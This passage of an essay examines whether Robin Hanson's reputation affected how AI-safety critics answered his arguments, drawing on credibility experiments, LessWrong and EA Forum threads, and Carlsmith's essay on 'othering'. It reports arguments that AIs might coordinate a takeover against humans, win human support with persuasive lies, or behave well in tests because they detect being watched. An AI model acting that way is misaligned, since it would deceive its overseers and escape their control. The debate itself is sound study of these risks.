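Two more recent studies measured how information about a person affects people's use of what he says. The first, *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), tested whether people who disagree with someone about politics also trust him less on a task unrelated to politics.

American volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, saw coloured shapes and guessed whether each one was a "blap". No rule determined which shapes were blaps, so the volunteers could not learn to identify them. Between shapes, they agreed or disagreed with political statements. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four other "participants", which were really computer programs represented by animal photographs. Two of these agreed with the volunteer on 80 percent of the political statements and two on 20 percent. Within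 each pair, one was right on about 80 percent of the shapes and the other on about 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

After the political part of the experiment, the volunteers judged 120 new shapes. For each one, they made a guess, chose which of two programs to hear from, saw its answer and could change their own. They expected a bonus that depended on their performance, so they had a reason to pick whichever program was good at shapes. The four programs were offered equally often, so each would get 25 percent of the choices if nobody had a preference.

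| Program | Chosen, exp. 1 | Chosen, exp. 2 | Competence rating (0–100), exp. 1 | Competence rating, exp. 2 | Volunteer switched answer after disagreement, exp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 | 62% |
| Like-minded, random | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 | 57% |
| Opposed, accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 | 58% |
| Opposed, random | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 | 42% |

In both experiments, volunteers rated a program that shared their politics but guessed at random as better with shapes than one that disagreed with them politically but was usually right. Political agreement affected the competence ratings about twice as much as actual accuracy did. Volunteers also preferred hearing from the like-minded guesser to hearing from the accurate opponent, but this preference was statistically significant only in the first experiment. The second showed a gap in the same direction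 that could have been due to chance. The same team ran both experiments, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

The last column is the most interesting for Hanson's case. When volunteers had chosen to hear from the accurate opponent and he disagreed with them, they changed their answers 58 percent of the time, almost as often as for the accurate ally. But they chose to hear from him much less often. For a competent person with the wrong politics, most of the loss came before he had said anything, at the same stage where the cost of reading makes reputation matter most. (This column covers only the 70 volunteers who chose each program at least once, so it is the shakiest part of the table.)

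This finding is limited because the volunteers saw only answers, without arguments that might have made the source matter less. Marks and colleagues also included only people who could reliably tell which programs shared their politics (97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second), so people who don't notice such differences may be less affected.

It is also unclear which way the effect would push for Hanson. He has much in common with rationalists, including an interest in bias, prediction markets and the far future, so they might overrate him on subjects he knows less about. On AI, however, he disagrees with them. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people judged financial assets and saw what someone else thought of them. They gave the other person plenty of credit for correct judgements they had agreed with, but barely any for correct judgements they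 had disagreed with. A reader who expected foom might likewise give Hanson little credit for the times he turned out to be right.

### Attacks on the person

The second study, *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018), compared attacks on a scientist with attacks on his data. It gave 439 American psychology students a list of claims, each from a named researcher. In one, a Dr. Martinez reported that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The claims were invented or obscure so that no student would already have a firm opinion. Half of the claims being tested appeared alone, and the other half each came with a sentence of criticism. The students rated how far they favoured or opposed each claim itself, on a scale from 1 to 6.

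There were six kinds of criticism. One pointed to a flaw in the research, for example that Martinez had no control group. Another accused him of fabricating data in that research. The other four were about Martinez himself rather than this research: that he had fabricated data in an earlier paper, that he was a paid consultant to the manufacturer, that his degree came from a university with very low standards, or that other researchers in his field thought he was sloppy.

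Barnes and colleagues expected the purely personal attacks to do less damage than the attacks on the data, but two of them did not. Past fraud lowered agreement by 0.79 of a point and the consulting job by 0.59, statistically no different from the 0.63 for the missing control group. The poor degree and the reputation for sloppiness had no reliable effect, at 0.07 and 0.15. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 199 adults from 39 states, where past fraud lowered agreement by 0.93.

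Some of this is sensible, since someone who has faked data once is more likely to do it again, and someone paid by the manufacturer may have biased the results. It is harder to see why a reputation for sloppy work should have no effect, since sloppiness bears directly on whether a finding is sound. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people's trust depends on someone's ability, goodwill and integrity, and that attacks on goodwill or integrity do more harm than attacks on ability.

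If that is right, the effect of Hanson's reputation depends on which part of it readers have in mind. Calling him "contrarian" mostly questions his judgement, so it resembles the two attacks that failed. Calling him "creepy", or suspecting that he raises questions to provoke people, questions his goodwill and could damage his credibility more. This is a guess from the pattern of results, though. Nobody in these experiments read a claim by a scientist who had published something offensive on another subject, and no one has accused Hanson of faking anything.

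*Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a 2014 review, describes two experiments on when personal attacks seem fair. They were built on the idea that an insult looks more reasonable when it passes for a challenge to the speaker's authority. By that standard, it matters whether the speaker relied on his authority. Hanson did so in February 2026, when he listed his credentials and told readers to listen to him, so a reader who answers by questioning his credentials is replying to what he wrote. A reader who answers the locomotive data by bringing up the rape post is not addressing the data.

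### Rationalist readers and experimental volunteers

The students and online workers in these studies had known their sources for a few minutes and had almost nothing else to go on. Rationalists have read Hanson for years, and many of them know far more about AI than the participants knew about blaps or foot powder. People rely on reputation most when they can't judge for themselves, so the effects should be smaller among readers who have worked through his arguments. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier study in which, unlike in theirs, a researcher's methods affected his credibility much more than who had paid him. They think one reason may be that its subjects were scientists and theirs were not.

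Education may not do much to stop a speaker's reputation from affecting belief. In the second experiment by Barnes and colleagues, neither schooling nor the volunteers' own rating of their scientific knowledge made a detectable difference to how they responded, though with 199 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. It is also unclear how much it helps that rationalists have a principle against judging arguments by their authors. Most of them know the principle, and some surely apply it, but it covers only arguments they have read. Someone who is confident of following it has less reason to wonder why he never got round to reading Hanson's latest work. Hanson would presumably expect this, since he argues that people hide their motives from themselves.

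These studies suggest that the discount would be hard to see for a respected insider like Hanson. His friends would still invite him, and people who heard him out would judge his arguments almost fairly. If his reputation hurt him at all, it would mostly be by reducing the number of people who heard him out. A reader who worked through his argument and still gave it less weight because it was his would be much clearer evidence, but people seldom admit to that in print.

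## His 2022 complaint of being ignored, and the answers it drew

On June 23, 2022, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson recalled being a relative skeptic when the conversation about AI risk was just starting, "but I was part of the conversation". He wrote that it had since become much larger, and that "it seems years since others in this convo engaged me on it".

Hanson could observe some of this. He knew whether people in the field were answering his posts, and he could see that most of those who wrote about AI risk disagreed with him. The rest was guesswork, and he said so. He thought he might be closer to the people who had considered working on AI risk and "found better things to do", and he added that far more resources are available to support advocates than skeptics. He also acknowledged that the others might all understand something he had missed.

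Hanson comes closest to explaining his isolation in his remark about resources. A hundred people might look into AI risk and twenty find it convincing. If fifteen of those twenty then write about it, but only two of the other eighty do, readers will find fifteen believers and two skeptics, although most people who looked were unconvinced. In that case Hanson would be just as isolated even without his contrarian reputation. But he gave no figures, and some of the people who left may have been convinced and preferred another job.

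He doesn't mention his reputation in the post, which is a little odd for someone who sees status and hidden motives in so much of human behaviour. But people who skip a writer's work don't usually tell him why, and Hanson may also have suspected a reason he would have found awkward to publish. The post is therefore decent evidence that he got few replies, but poor evidence about whether his reputation was the reason.

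The lack of replies does not mean that Hanson was ignored entirely. AI Impacts had interviewed him at length about AI in September 2019, less than three years earlier. He also got plenty of attention outside the field. In *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, his own list of coverage, the items from mid-September 2021 to early April 2022 are all about aliens. Hanson had been developing a theory of "grabby" aliens, civilizations that expand at about half the speed of light and that humans might meet in roughly a billion years. Interviewers may have preferred to hear from him about aliens rather than AI, or they may only have been asking about his latest work. People who reply to blog posts also tend to reply to the latest ones.

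### Complaints before 2022

Hanson had been making similar complaints for years. Several appear in *Our Future*, a collection of his posts on Arjun Panickssery's website. In July 2014 Hanson read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a few dozen reviews of it. Only two reviews, both on GoodReads, mentioned his main objection, that one small project could hardly out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He said Bostrom himself barely discussed the issue in 300 pages. Hanson concluded that this "makes it look like I'm the one with the problem", and explained his objection again in the hope that someone would show him his mistake. He made the same request in nearly the same words in 2022.

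By August 2017 he was complaining about the whole field of AI risk, which he said had become "something of an industry" with more going on than he could keep track of. As far as he could tell, foom was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now, yet he found almost no recent discussion of how likely it was, and nothing as deep as his debate with Yudkowsky. The next day he ran a Twitter poll asking people who thought AI risk was a priority whether their reason was foom, AIs with bad values, or a collapse of property rights.

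The scandal over redistributing sex came in April 2018, so it can't have caused the neglect he described in 2014 and 2017. His posts on rape and cuckoldry were old enough to have played a part. But in both years he complained that people had neglected a question, and they seem to have neglected it no matter who raised it. Bostrom's reviewers could have asked how likely foom was without having heard of Hanson.

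In May 2008, Hanson said that his nine years in AI research had left him close to the field's "old-timers", who expected progress to come from many small innovations. In an addition to the post, he noted that Yudkowsky seemed to think the young tend to be right when they disagree with the old, because most of the elders have "hopelessly obsolete arms and armor". Hanson bet that in twenty years Yudkowsky's estimate of the best age would be twenty years higher. So his main opponent already had a general reason to discount people like him, which was that their training was out of date. The later charge that Hanson hasn't kept up with the literature grew out of that argument.

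The second remark, from February 2019, is about other people's good reputations. Hanson had suggested that people who fear a single dominant AI may be repeating the old mistake of overestimating how easily one firm can take over an economy. The blogger Peter McCluskey had considered a bias of this kind and doubted that it explained much, partly because Yudkowsky and Bostrom didn't seem especially prone to it. Hanson called it "crazy cultish" to put much weight on the bias-resisting abilities of two particular people. This is the closest he comes to blaming prestige, since extra trust in Yudkowsky and Bostrom would hurt critics such as Hanson much as distrust of him would. But McCluskey was making a modest point about track records, and asking who is usually reliable is compatible with Hanson's own theory of disagreement.

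### The LessWrong thread

Within three days of the 2022 post, someone linked to it on LessWrong in a thread titled *Linkpost*. They called it an interesting critique, said "I think he is wrong", and asked how others would respond. A reader might well reach a verdict before having a rebuttal because they were discounting Hanson, or because they had seen the same arguments in earlier years.

The longest reply came from a commenter who calls "What 2026 looks like" his own work, which identifies him as Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. He began by saying he didn't feel much motivated to engage because Hanson was giving his own argument for safety instead of answering the arguments for risk. He said Hanson had written as if only people who expect lumpy progress had a special reason to fear AI coups, but plenty of people who don't expect it, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, fear them too.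 Kokotajlo wanted Hanson to read those people and say which of their premises was false.

This is a fair criticism, because Hanson had said he was "honestly puzzled" by experts who think this way but had not looked very hard for their reasons. Christiano was one of the people who could have explained them. But Hanson's argument for safety was also a kind of answer. He thinks AI should be presumed to resemble earlier technologies until someone shows otherwise, while Kokotajlo thinks the arguments for danger are strong enough that a skeptic has to find the flaw in them.

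To get around this, Kokotajlo proposed that Hanson read "What 2026 looks like", Kokotajlo's year-by-year story of how AI might develop, say which part was implausible and suggest a better version. The two could then continue the story together until the coup, which Kokotajlo expected in 2027 or 2028. If Hanson still thought a coup unlikely, Kokotajlo proposed that he write an equally detailed story of his own for Kokotajlo to criticize.

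### Would AIs side with each other?

Despite his lack of motivation, Kokotajlo argued at length against one sentence of the post, in which Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky claims, "quite implausibly", that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into a single system and so escape the checks that competition provides. Kokotajlo answered with a passage in which Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim, that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because humans can't join agreements that depend on reading a superintelligence's code. This doesn't require a merger, so Hanson had rebutted a stronger claim than his opponents needed.

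Kokotajlo's evidence was mostly historical. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagined a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe who advises his people to sign treaties and rely on the balance of power that protects the European nations from one another. Kokotajlo wrote that this prophet "would have been disastrously wrong".

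He then asked which alliances would last. Several AIs might join with humans against another AI, but after winning they would have to decide whom to turn on next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two AI factions have strengths of 45 and 40 and that humans have 15. The weaker faction can win with human support, 55 to 45. If both factions grow tenfold while humans stay as they are, the weaker one loses even with human support, 415 to 450. Human support no longer changes who wins, and Kokotajlo thought humans might become a burden, since a faction that doesn't have to spare them can fight more freely. He added that a faction could win human support more easily with persuasive lies than with honest promises. Rival factions might also never form if most AIs were copies of one model or had very similar training.

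Someone then replied who was evidently Hanson, because Kokotajlo addresses him as the person who made the post's arguments. He had read "What 2026 looks like" and didn't see what was problematic about the scenario or why anyone should prepare for it in advance. Kokotajlo apologized and explained that the catastrophe came later, in a part he had never got around to writing. In his brief sketch of that part, chatbots with the wrong goals become skilled planners, persuaders and programmers by about 2027 and slowly accumulate power until a coalition of AIs controls the future.

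Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would get powerful, but was skeptical that they would "naturally form a coalition of them against us". Kokotajlo had compared AIs to humans ganging up on horses. Hanson answered that horses are terrible at coordination, and that they never built humans or brought them into a horse society where each human served a particular horse.

Kokotajlo thought that humans are just as terrible at coordination compared with AIs, and that building the AIs helps only if the builders can make them want the right things. To test whether it matters that AIs start out as servants, he imagined European explorers in 1500 reaching Atlantis, an island empire with the technology of ancient Greece. Cliffs surround it, so nobody can land without permission. Its laws forbid Atlanteans to learn any other language or to understand European ideas, although they may use European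 guns. The laws represent humans' inability to keep up with AIs. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen, and by 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Hanson's reasons for calm would apply, since the change was gradual and the Europeans began as servants, but Kokotajlo thought the Atlanteans of 1500 should still have been afraid.

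The story is a good answer to the point about service, but a weaker one to the point about building. The Europeans land in Atlantis with a language and loyalties of their own, whereas people who build an AI have some say in what it is like. The main disagreement is over how much say they have, and Hanson's post largely leaves that problem to each AI's owner. He didn't answer the Atlantis story in the thread. On this occasion, at least, an opponent was willing to argue with him, and wrote far more than he did.

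Another reader asked Kokotajlo for key readings on why AIs would be better at coordinating. He knew of no single one that contained all the arguments, so he listed four himself:

1. Humans are far from perfect at cooperation, so AIs will eventually surpass them at it, as at most things.
2. AIs may have methods that humans lack, such as reading each other's source code.
3. Coordination has improved throughout history and will probably go on improving.
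4. Humans have already carried out successful coups, and AIs need only be somewhat smarter and more rational than they are.

He conceded that people might be able to train AIs to betray each other, but didn't expect it to happen by default. This partly excuses Hanson. Kokotajlo had told him to read the arguments for risk, but no single text contained the case for expecting AI coalitions, and Kokotajlo had not written down the catastrophic part of his own story.

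No commenter in the thread cited Hanson's reputation as a reason to reject his argument or ignore him. Nobody mentioned rape, the redistribution of sex or his fondness for strange ideas. One commenter mentioned his other work favorably, and was "slightly baffled" that someone who had examined so lucidly how corporations go wrong would expect the same methods to control a cluster of AIs with a single goal. This is some evidence that his reputation did not lead people to discount his views, but only for those who commented.

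Some commenters did discuss his main question, why the work had to start now. One called his case "a pretty good argument", because Holden Karnofsky, an influential figure in effective altruism, saw a one in three chance that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century. Another replied that a two in three chance of its arriving made it easily the most important thing going on. A third objected, much as Hanson's post had, that AI arriving within decades isn't enough to justify acting now, and that there must also be something useful to do now that beats investing the money. Nobody named a particular piece of work. Kokotajlo's dates came closest to an answer, since someone who expects a coup in 2027 or 2028 has no time to wait.

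### Trying again after 2022

Hanson restated his position again in 2023. In *While I've written on this many times before*, a discussion of that restatement, one reader remarked that little had changed between him and Yudkowsky over the years. Hanson was also frustrated that people wouldn't act on his advice. *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, an undated post on Overcoming Bias, describes the policy response to advanced AI that he considers most obviously helpful. He wrote that he had long known many people who said they were very worried, but had yet to motivate any of them to pursue it.

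He proposes splitting an investment, such as a $100 share in a fund of global assets, into two certificates. One pays out the share if machines suddenly take most jobs by a given date, for example if labour force participation falls from above 35 percent to below 10 percent within ten years. The other pays it out if they don't. The pair is always worth $100, so whoever splits the share takes no risk. Workers buy the first certificate, and investors who doubt the danger buy the second. If the first sells for $3, the price implies a chance of roughly 3 percent.

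People had reasons to ignore this plan that had nothing to do with its author. Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 percent annual risk would cost $300 a year, but that covers only one year's wages, and the job would be gone for good. Replacing the wage permanently takes $750,000 at a 4 percent return, and insuring that sum against the same risk would cost $7,500 a year. Returns might be much higher in an automated economy, which would lower the price. Readers on Overcoming Bias suggested that the danger is too abstract for most people, that machines would make everything cheap anyway, and that owners powerful enough to let others starve might not honour the contracts. Rationalists who expect AI to kill everyone have a simpler reason, since they expect nobody to be left to collect. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that an insured worker would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged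 society. Hanson responded that the more people are insured, the less damage there will be.

When Hanson asked people to discuss AI risk, they generally did. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023) lists sixteen people who had accepted his invitation, mostly for recorded conversations, including Mowshowitz, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy funder of AI safety work. This suggests that the community did not shun him, although nearly everyone wanted to talk about AI after the new chatbots appeared, and Hanson still had to ask.

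Hanson came away with a theory of why people disagree that doesn't involve his reputation. He thinks some people "other" AIs more than others do, much as some people distrust foreigners. His evidence is that people who feel partial to humans also tend to see AIs as selfish, deceptive and able to coordinate a violent revolution. Kokotajlo had argued for the last of these opinions in several long comments a year earlier, and Hanson was now treating it as a symptom of othering. The opinions may well go together, but they would also do so if one good argument had convinced the same people of all of them. Hanson admitted that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of strange minds, but added that this "doesn't obviously make me wrong", a defense his opponents could also make of their partiality to humans.

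## The reasons critics gave for rejecting his AI arguments

Hanson attributed his opponents' fears to their attitude toward AIs, but from 2023 on many opponents gave their own reasons for disagreeing with him. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, far more people were arguing about AI, and Hanson published several pieces in quick succession that drew written replies. Critics may have left out reasons they found embarrassing or hadn't noticed, but readers can at least check the reasons they gave in these replies.

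### A chain of assumptions

Hanson began on March 3, 2023, with *AI risk again*, in which he restated his position and predicted a transition lasting about a decade. He based part of his case for calm on how well people control organizations now. Leaders of firms, armies and governments take more than it would cost to hire someone else for the job, at the expense of owners, customers and citizens. Economists call the excess a rent, and Hanson uses its size as a rough gauge of control problems. He thinks rents today are significant but competition keeps them tolerable. AI managers would be faster than their human owners and culturally distant from them, so he allowed that rents might double or quadruple, but he thought humans would still do well.

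Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers now take 5 percent of what a firm produces and AI managers would take 20. The owners' share would fall from 95 percent to 80, but if the economy doubled every few months, their income would recover in about a month. That depends on the AIs continuing to hand over the 80 percent, and most of the critics doubted that they would.

Hanson answered that the disaster his critics feared requires too many things to happen together. One small venture would have to find an extremely powerful innovation and keep rivals from using it. The system it builds would have to be far smarter than everyone else in most areas, manage its huge internal coordination problems, and be an agent with its own plans instead of a tool. Its goals, which looked fine in testing, would then have to turn out nearly unrelated to what its owners wanted. In his Quillette essay *What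 Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (April 14, 2023), he put the probability of this at "much less than one percent".

That figure depends on how independent the assumptions are. To use invented numbers again, five unrelated assumptions with a 40 percent chance each have about a 1 percent chance of all being true. If the first one being true raises the chance of each of the others to 80 percent, the chance that all five are true is about 16 percent. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this objection to the April essay, pointing out that an AI able to improve itself would make a large jump and a broad gain in ability likely to happen together. A LessWrong reader thought one assumption, that an AI's goals change as it grows, was unnecessary because the goals could be wrong from the start.

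### Whether history is a guide

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* is the most systematic rebuttal of Hanson's March restatement of his AI arguments. Its writer, who belonged to Yudkowsky's camp, expressed "huge respect" for Hanson's rationality and then went through his post claim by claim, first disputing his use of historical growth rates to predict how long the transition to an AI economy would take.

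The critic argued that people need to understand how something works before they can tell which trend applies to it, and that by then the trend has little to add. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb falling on New York would kill everyone on Earth, for example, people would work out how much energy the bomb releases and how losing the region would affect the world. They wouldn't point out that past economic transitions took much longer than an explosion. The critic allowed one exception, for known biases. Someone who expects a project to take a month should correct that estimate if such projects usually take a year.

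A LessWrong commenter added that Hanson was extrapolating from three earlier transitions, which leave a very wide margin of error. If the true figure could as easily be one year, there would be much less time to find problems through ordinary testing.

Hanson evidently replied under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, since one commenter there defends "my post". He complained that the critic called his estimates arbitrary but offered "no other basis for estimating such rates", and that a mere logical possibility couldn't support so many unlikely assumptions. The critic replied that simple designs probably exist for a machine that can plan its way to almost any outcome, and asked why the path to the first one should be long. This reply doesn't give a rate either, but the critic needs only a fair chance that the trend will break, while Hanson needs the trend to hold well enough to leave time for testing.

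Hanson had also said that large parts of the world took off together in each earlier revolution, which a LessWrong commenter thought obviously wrong. Humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in part of East Africa, and the other hominids are gone except for some shared genes. Farming began with between 100,000 and a million people in Mesopotamia, and few hunter-gatherers remain. This objection is strong for human origins but weaker for industry, since most farmers' descendants took other jobs and did not die out. By the commenter's count, the people and equipment devoted to AI already match or exceed what went into the start of any of the three revolutions. On that count, the danger comes from a whole industry, which is closer to Hanson's picture of many competing firms than to foom, but people could still die out as the other hominids did.

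Hanson listed the assumptions behind foom, and the critic replied briefly that rivals don't matter because a superintelligence could build its own economy, that internal coordination would be easy for something so capable, and that a system that isn't an agent is only a small modification away from being one. These answers describe what a superintelligence could do once it existed. A commenter who was apparently Hanson objected that a single dominant AI appears only after foom, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

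This is a fair complaint, and another commenter gave a good reply. He or she argued that the owners could fail without being outwitted, because they had no agreed measure of which abilities are dangerous, no way to stop a training run when a model crosses a limit, and competitors close behind them. Hanson, if it was him, answered that businesses track revenue closely and would soon notice unhappy customers. The commenter didn't expect a hostile AI to hurt revenue before it was ready to take over. Someone else pointed out that ordinary testing had missed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, for about two years, and a worse-designed piece of logging code for about seven.

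Some commenters in that discussion did not side with the critic. One said that recent books had convinced them that Yudkowsky was "very wrong" to think humans had stumbled on a core of general intelligence. On this view, humans pulled ahead of other apes mainly by getting better at passing on knowledge, which removes one of the main precedents for a sudden leap by a machine. The same commenter thought that Hanson had written for the average technologist or academic and had better explained his disagreement with Yudkowsky in *The Age of Em*. Another called Hanson "shockingly prescient" because language models that imitate people could play the part he had given to ems. That counts a little against the explanation that his scenario simply came to look dated.

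### Arguments he had not addressed

Many readers complained that Hanson hadn't answered the case for danger. One wrote on Overcoming Bias that skeptics should acknowledge a list of standard ideas, including instrumental convergence (the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek power and resources) and mesa-optimizers (trained systems that have come to pursue goals of their own). Hanson replied that he thought he understood these ideas, but that the reader seemed to want him to "take a public test" on them even if they weren't relevant to his argument.

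At least one of the critics' reasons was relevant. Another reader pointed out that a mesa-optimizer might behave well in tests because it had worked out that it was being watched, so a decade of testing could miss the problem. Hanson therefore had to believe either that such systems are unlikely to arise or that they are easy to catch, and the reader couldn't tell which. Hanson had mentioned that an AI might hide its intentions from its owners, but only as part of the foom scenario he rejected.

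He was more forthcoming when someone brought up his own record. A commenter linked to a criticism by Gwern, a widely read pseudonymous writer on AI, and said Gwern accused Hanson of not facing his failed predictions. Hanson replied that Gwern hadn't quoted him. He said he didn't recall denying that machine learning could scale up, or saying that programmers must tailor algorithms heavily to each problem. He still expected ems and didn't see that anyone had disproved them. When readers asked for another debate with Yudkowsky, he said the invitation was "generally open".

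Critics also thought that Hanson misdescribed their views. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* graded him on an ideological Turing test, which requires stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent's allies would accept it as their own. It passed his summary of foom but failed him on two other points. Hanson had said that people worried about AI use a tiny risk to justify large cuts in progress, when most of them think the risk is at least 5 percent. He had also cited earlier scares about automation, roughly one every three decades since the 1930s. But the worriers believe the danger begins near human-level ability, so they learn little from false alarms about weaker machines.

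The Quillette essay annoyed people more. In it, Hanson wrote that "doomers" wanted stronger guarantees now instead of waiting until they understood the problems better. One LessWrong reader replied with specific reasons not to wait. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks systems built by today's methods will be predictably misaligned, and Yudkowsky thinks people may get only one chance to get it right. The reader told Hanson that he must have heard these points and probably knew Yudkowsky's views better than the reader did, so his sentence about doomers looked like "a cheap rhetorical trick". Another reader hadn't expected "such strawmanning from Hanson" and rewrote the passage.

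Because these readers thought Hanson well informed, they suspected that the sentence was unfair rather than careless. A reputation for knowledge can therefore make an omission look worse. Some of the arguments they accused him of ignoring were Yudkowsky's old ones, which Hanson had been debating since 2008, and this complicates the explanation that he stopped reading the field's newer work.

### Who chooses an AI's values

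In the Quillette essay, Hanson again argued that competition and the law would keep AIs in check, this time calling it "lawful capitalism". He added that an AI's actions would roughly reflect the values its makers and users chose, and that both would test it often because they would suffer most from its mistakes.

On LessWrong, one commenter called the claim about values the critical point of disagreement and argued that current technology doesn't let anyone choose an AI's values even roughly. A second, who was partly on Hanson's side, argued that GPT-4's makers must have had some success, because it behaved much better after training on human feedback than before. A third suspected that rough success wouldn't be enough for a far more capable system, whose good behaviour might not carry over to situations unlike its training. All three were arguing about how well training works, which economics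 can't settle.

Panickssery (2023) posted excerpts from the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in *"What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson*. The longest reply argued that Hanson treats AIs either as obedient tools or as persons with interests of their own. The commenter was more worried about something in between, like the henchmen in a crime film, who are strong and fast but follow instructions too literally. A government might tell such a system to disable an enemy's ability to attack and find that it had also shut down the enemy's hospitals and dams. This could happen without foom, so Hanson's low probability for foom doesn't address the worry.

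### Carlsmith on "othering"

Hanson opened the Quillette essay by accusing people of treating AIs as they have long treated other groups, marking them out for suspicion, exclusion or domination. He thought part of the reason was probably prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk from AI seriously, gave the most careful answer to this charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (Carlsmith 2024). He published it on January 9 as part of a series about otherness and control.

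Carlsmith began with what he considered misunderstandings. He wrote that Yudkowsky and people like him are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, and don't mind that such minds would be made of silicon. He also argued that some differences justify fear. If a man likes to murder people, it is reasonable to hold one's children close when he gains power, and nobody would call that intolerance. Ethics always draws lines somewhere, Carlsmith argued, since people think it is fine to own a laptop but not a slave.

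He then reconstructed Hanson's argument as follows:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They expect AIs to be likelier to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and likelier to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. Neither expectation is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards their own group.

The argument depends on whether the two expectations are true. Hanson can deny them by arguing that AIs will be more like today's people than worriers think, and that future humans will be less like today's people than worriers think.

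Hanson gives two reasons for claiming that AIs will be like people. Their makers will design them to fit jobs that humans do now, which will make them think and act roughly like humans, and laws will restrain them as they restrain humans. In the Quillette essay, he wrote that working adults could kill all the retired people and take their property, but that they refrain mainly out of fear rather than kindness. They fear being punished, and they fear that one successful grab would make it easier for someone to do the same to them.

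Carlsmith found this part of Hanson's case "under-argued". Training an AI to do a job doesn't show that it shares the values of the people who used to do it. The law protects people from murder partly because those who want to murder them don't have most of the force. If AIs hold most of the weapons, factories and police powers, it isn't obvious who would punish them. Carlsmith gave this part only a paragraph, which might look like a sign that he discounted Hanson's views, but he says he moved on because he found the other part more interesting.

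Hanson made that other part of the case in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, a blog post from the spring of 2023. He assumed that human cultures are very flexible, that they have changed at rates that roughly track economic growth, and that growth is likely to speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, people alive today may live to share the world with more powerful human descendants whose values they find alien. Hanson thought this scenario was close to the AI nightmare. The main differences, he wrote, are that AIs come from "metal and math" instead of parents, that foom is faster, and that one victorious AI would be less likely than a whole changed society to respect the property of older humans. He admitted that older humans would be far from safe in either case.

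Carlsmith thought Hanson might be exaggerating how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values once they had thought about them. But he was willing to suppose that Hanson was right, and that human values would drift until the future was worthless by present standards. In that case, he argued, people who care about the future need more control over it, including over their human descendants. Hanson had compared AIs to human descendants to persuade people to relax about AIs, but the same comparison could persuade them to worry about both.

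Hanson's usual answer is that people today should be glad the Greeks didn't control the future. Carlsmith thought this was the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If people carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that nobody had interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after full reflection. The traditional answer is that they would, because Aristotle would agree that slavery is wrong if someone could explain why, so preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

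But Hanson can't easily use that answer, since he denies that reasoning had much to do with the changes. He seems to hold that the Greeks would have been horrified by modern values even after reflection, and that people today should follow their example and leave the future alone. Carlsmith said this sounds like a recipe for a future that would horrify people today, however long they thought about it, and asked why that would be good. This is Carlsmith's strongest objection, because it doesn't depend on any prediction about AI. Hanson could reply that people shouldn't judge the future only by their own values, but he would need to offer another standard.

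Carlsmith conceded some points to Hanson. He objected to words such as "brainwashing" and "lobotomy" for attempts to influence the values of people who don't exist yet. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and someone diverts it so that it creates a different person, nobody has been brainwashed. But he added in a footnote that "brainwashing" may fit AI training better, because training doesn't create a mind from scratch. He felt some discomfort about controlling future people's values and thought Hanson was right to connect it with controlling AIs. In his next essay he called parts of the critique "uncompelling and implausible" but again said that Hanson was pointing at a real discomfort.

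A commenter thought Carlsmith had left out an important part of Hanson's view, that AIs would not naturally unite against humans. The commenter wrote that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't, because they don't think of themselves as a group. An AI plotting a takeover would have to tell other AIs, any of which might expose the plot. Another commenter replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably on the side of humans, and that otherwise the result might look much the same to people whether or not the AIs had united. Hanson and Kokotajlo had argued in June 2022 over whether AIs would unite against humans.

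Later exchanges of this quality are hard to find, though one conversation that touches on Carlsmith's question may be more recent. The game designer Frank Lantz reported it in an undated post, *Tales from the Drift Wars*, in which a speaker called Katja worries about AIs that only want to make a profit. Robin, evidently Hanson, replies that people already want to make a profit. That is true, but most people want money for the sake of other things, and Katja had just distinguished lasting values from passing tastes.

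In an undated thread, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence*, readers discussed an older version of the argument about descendants. One replied that humans have often disagreed with their ancestors but have seldom had both the power and the wish to exterminate them. Hanson addressed a similar objection in 2023. He wrote that anyone who thinks AIs would be far more dangerous than human descendants must be confident that human descendants would remain safe even if culture changed very fast, and he asked readers how sure they were of that.

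### Complaints about his manner

The reader who answered the 2012 argument also commented on its tone. Hanson had suggested that his opponents were proposing an atrocity against their descendants, then said that the proposal still deserved consideration. The reader called this "a very Robin Hanson take", a clear reference to his persona, but had already made a substantive objection.

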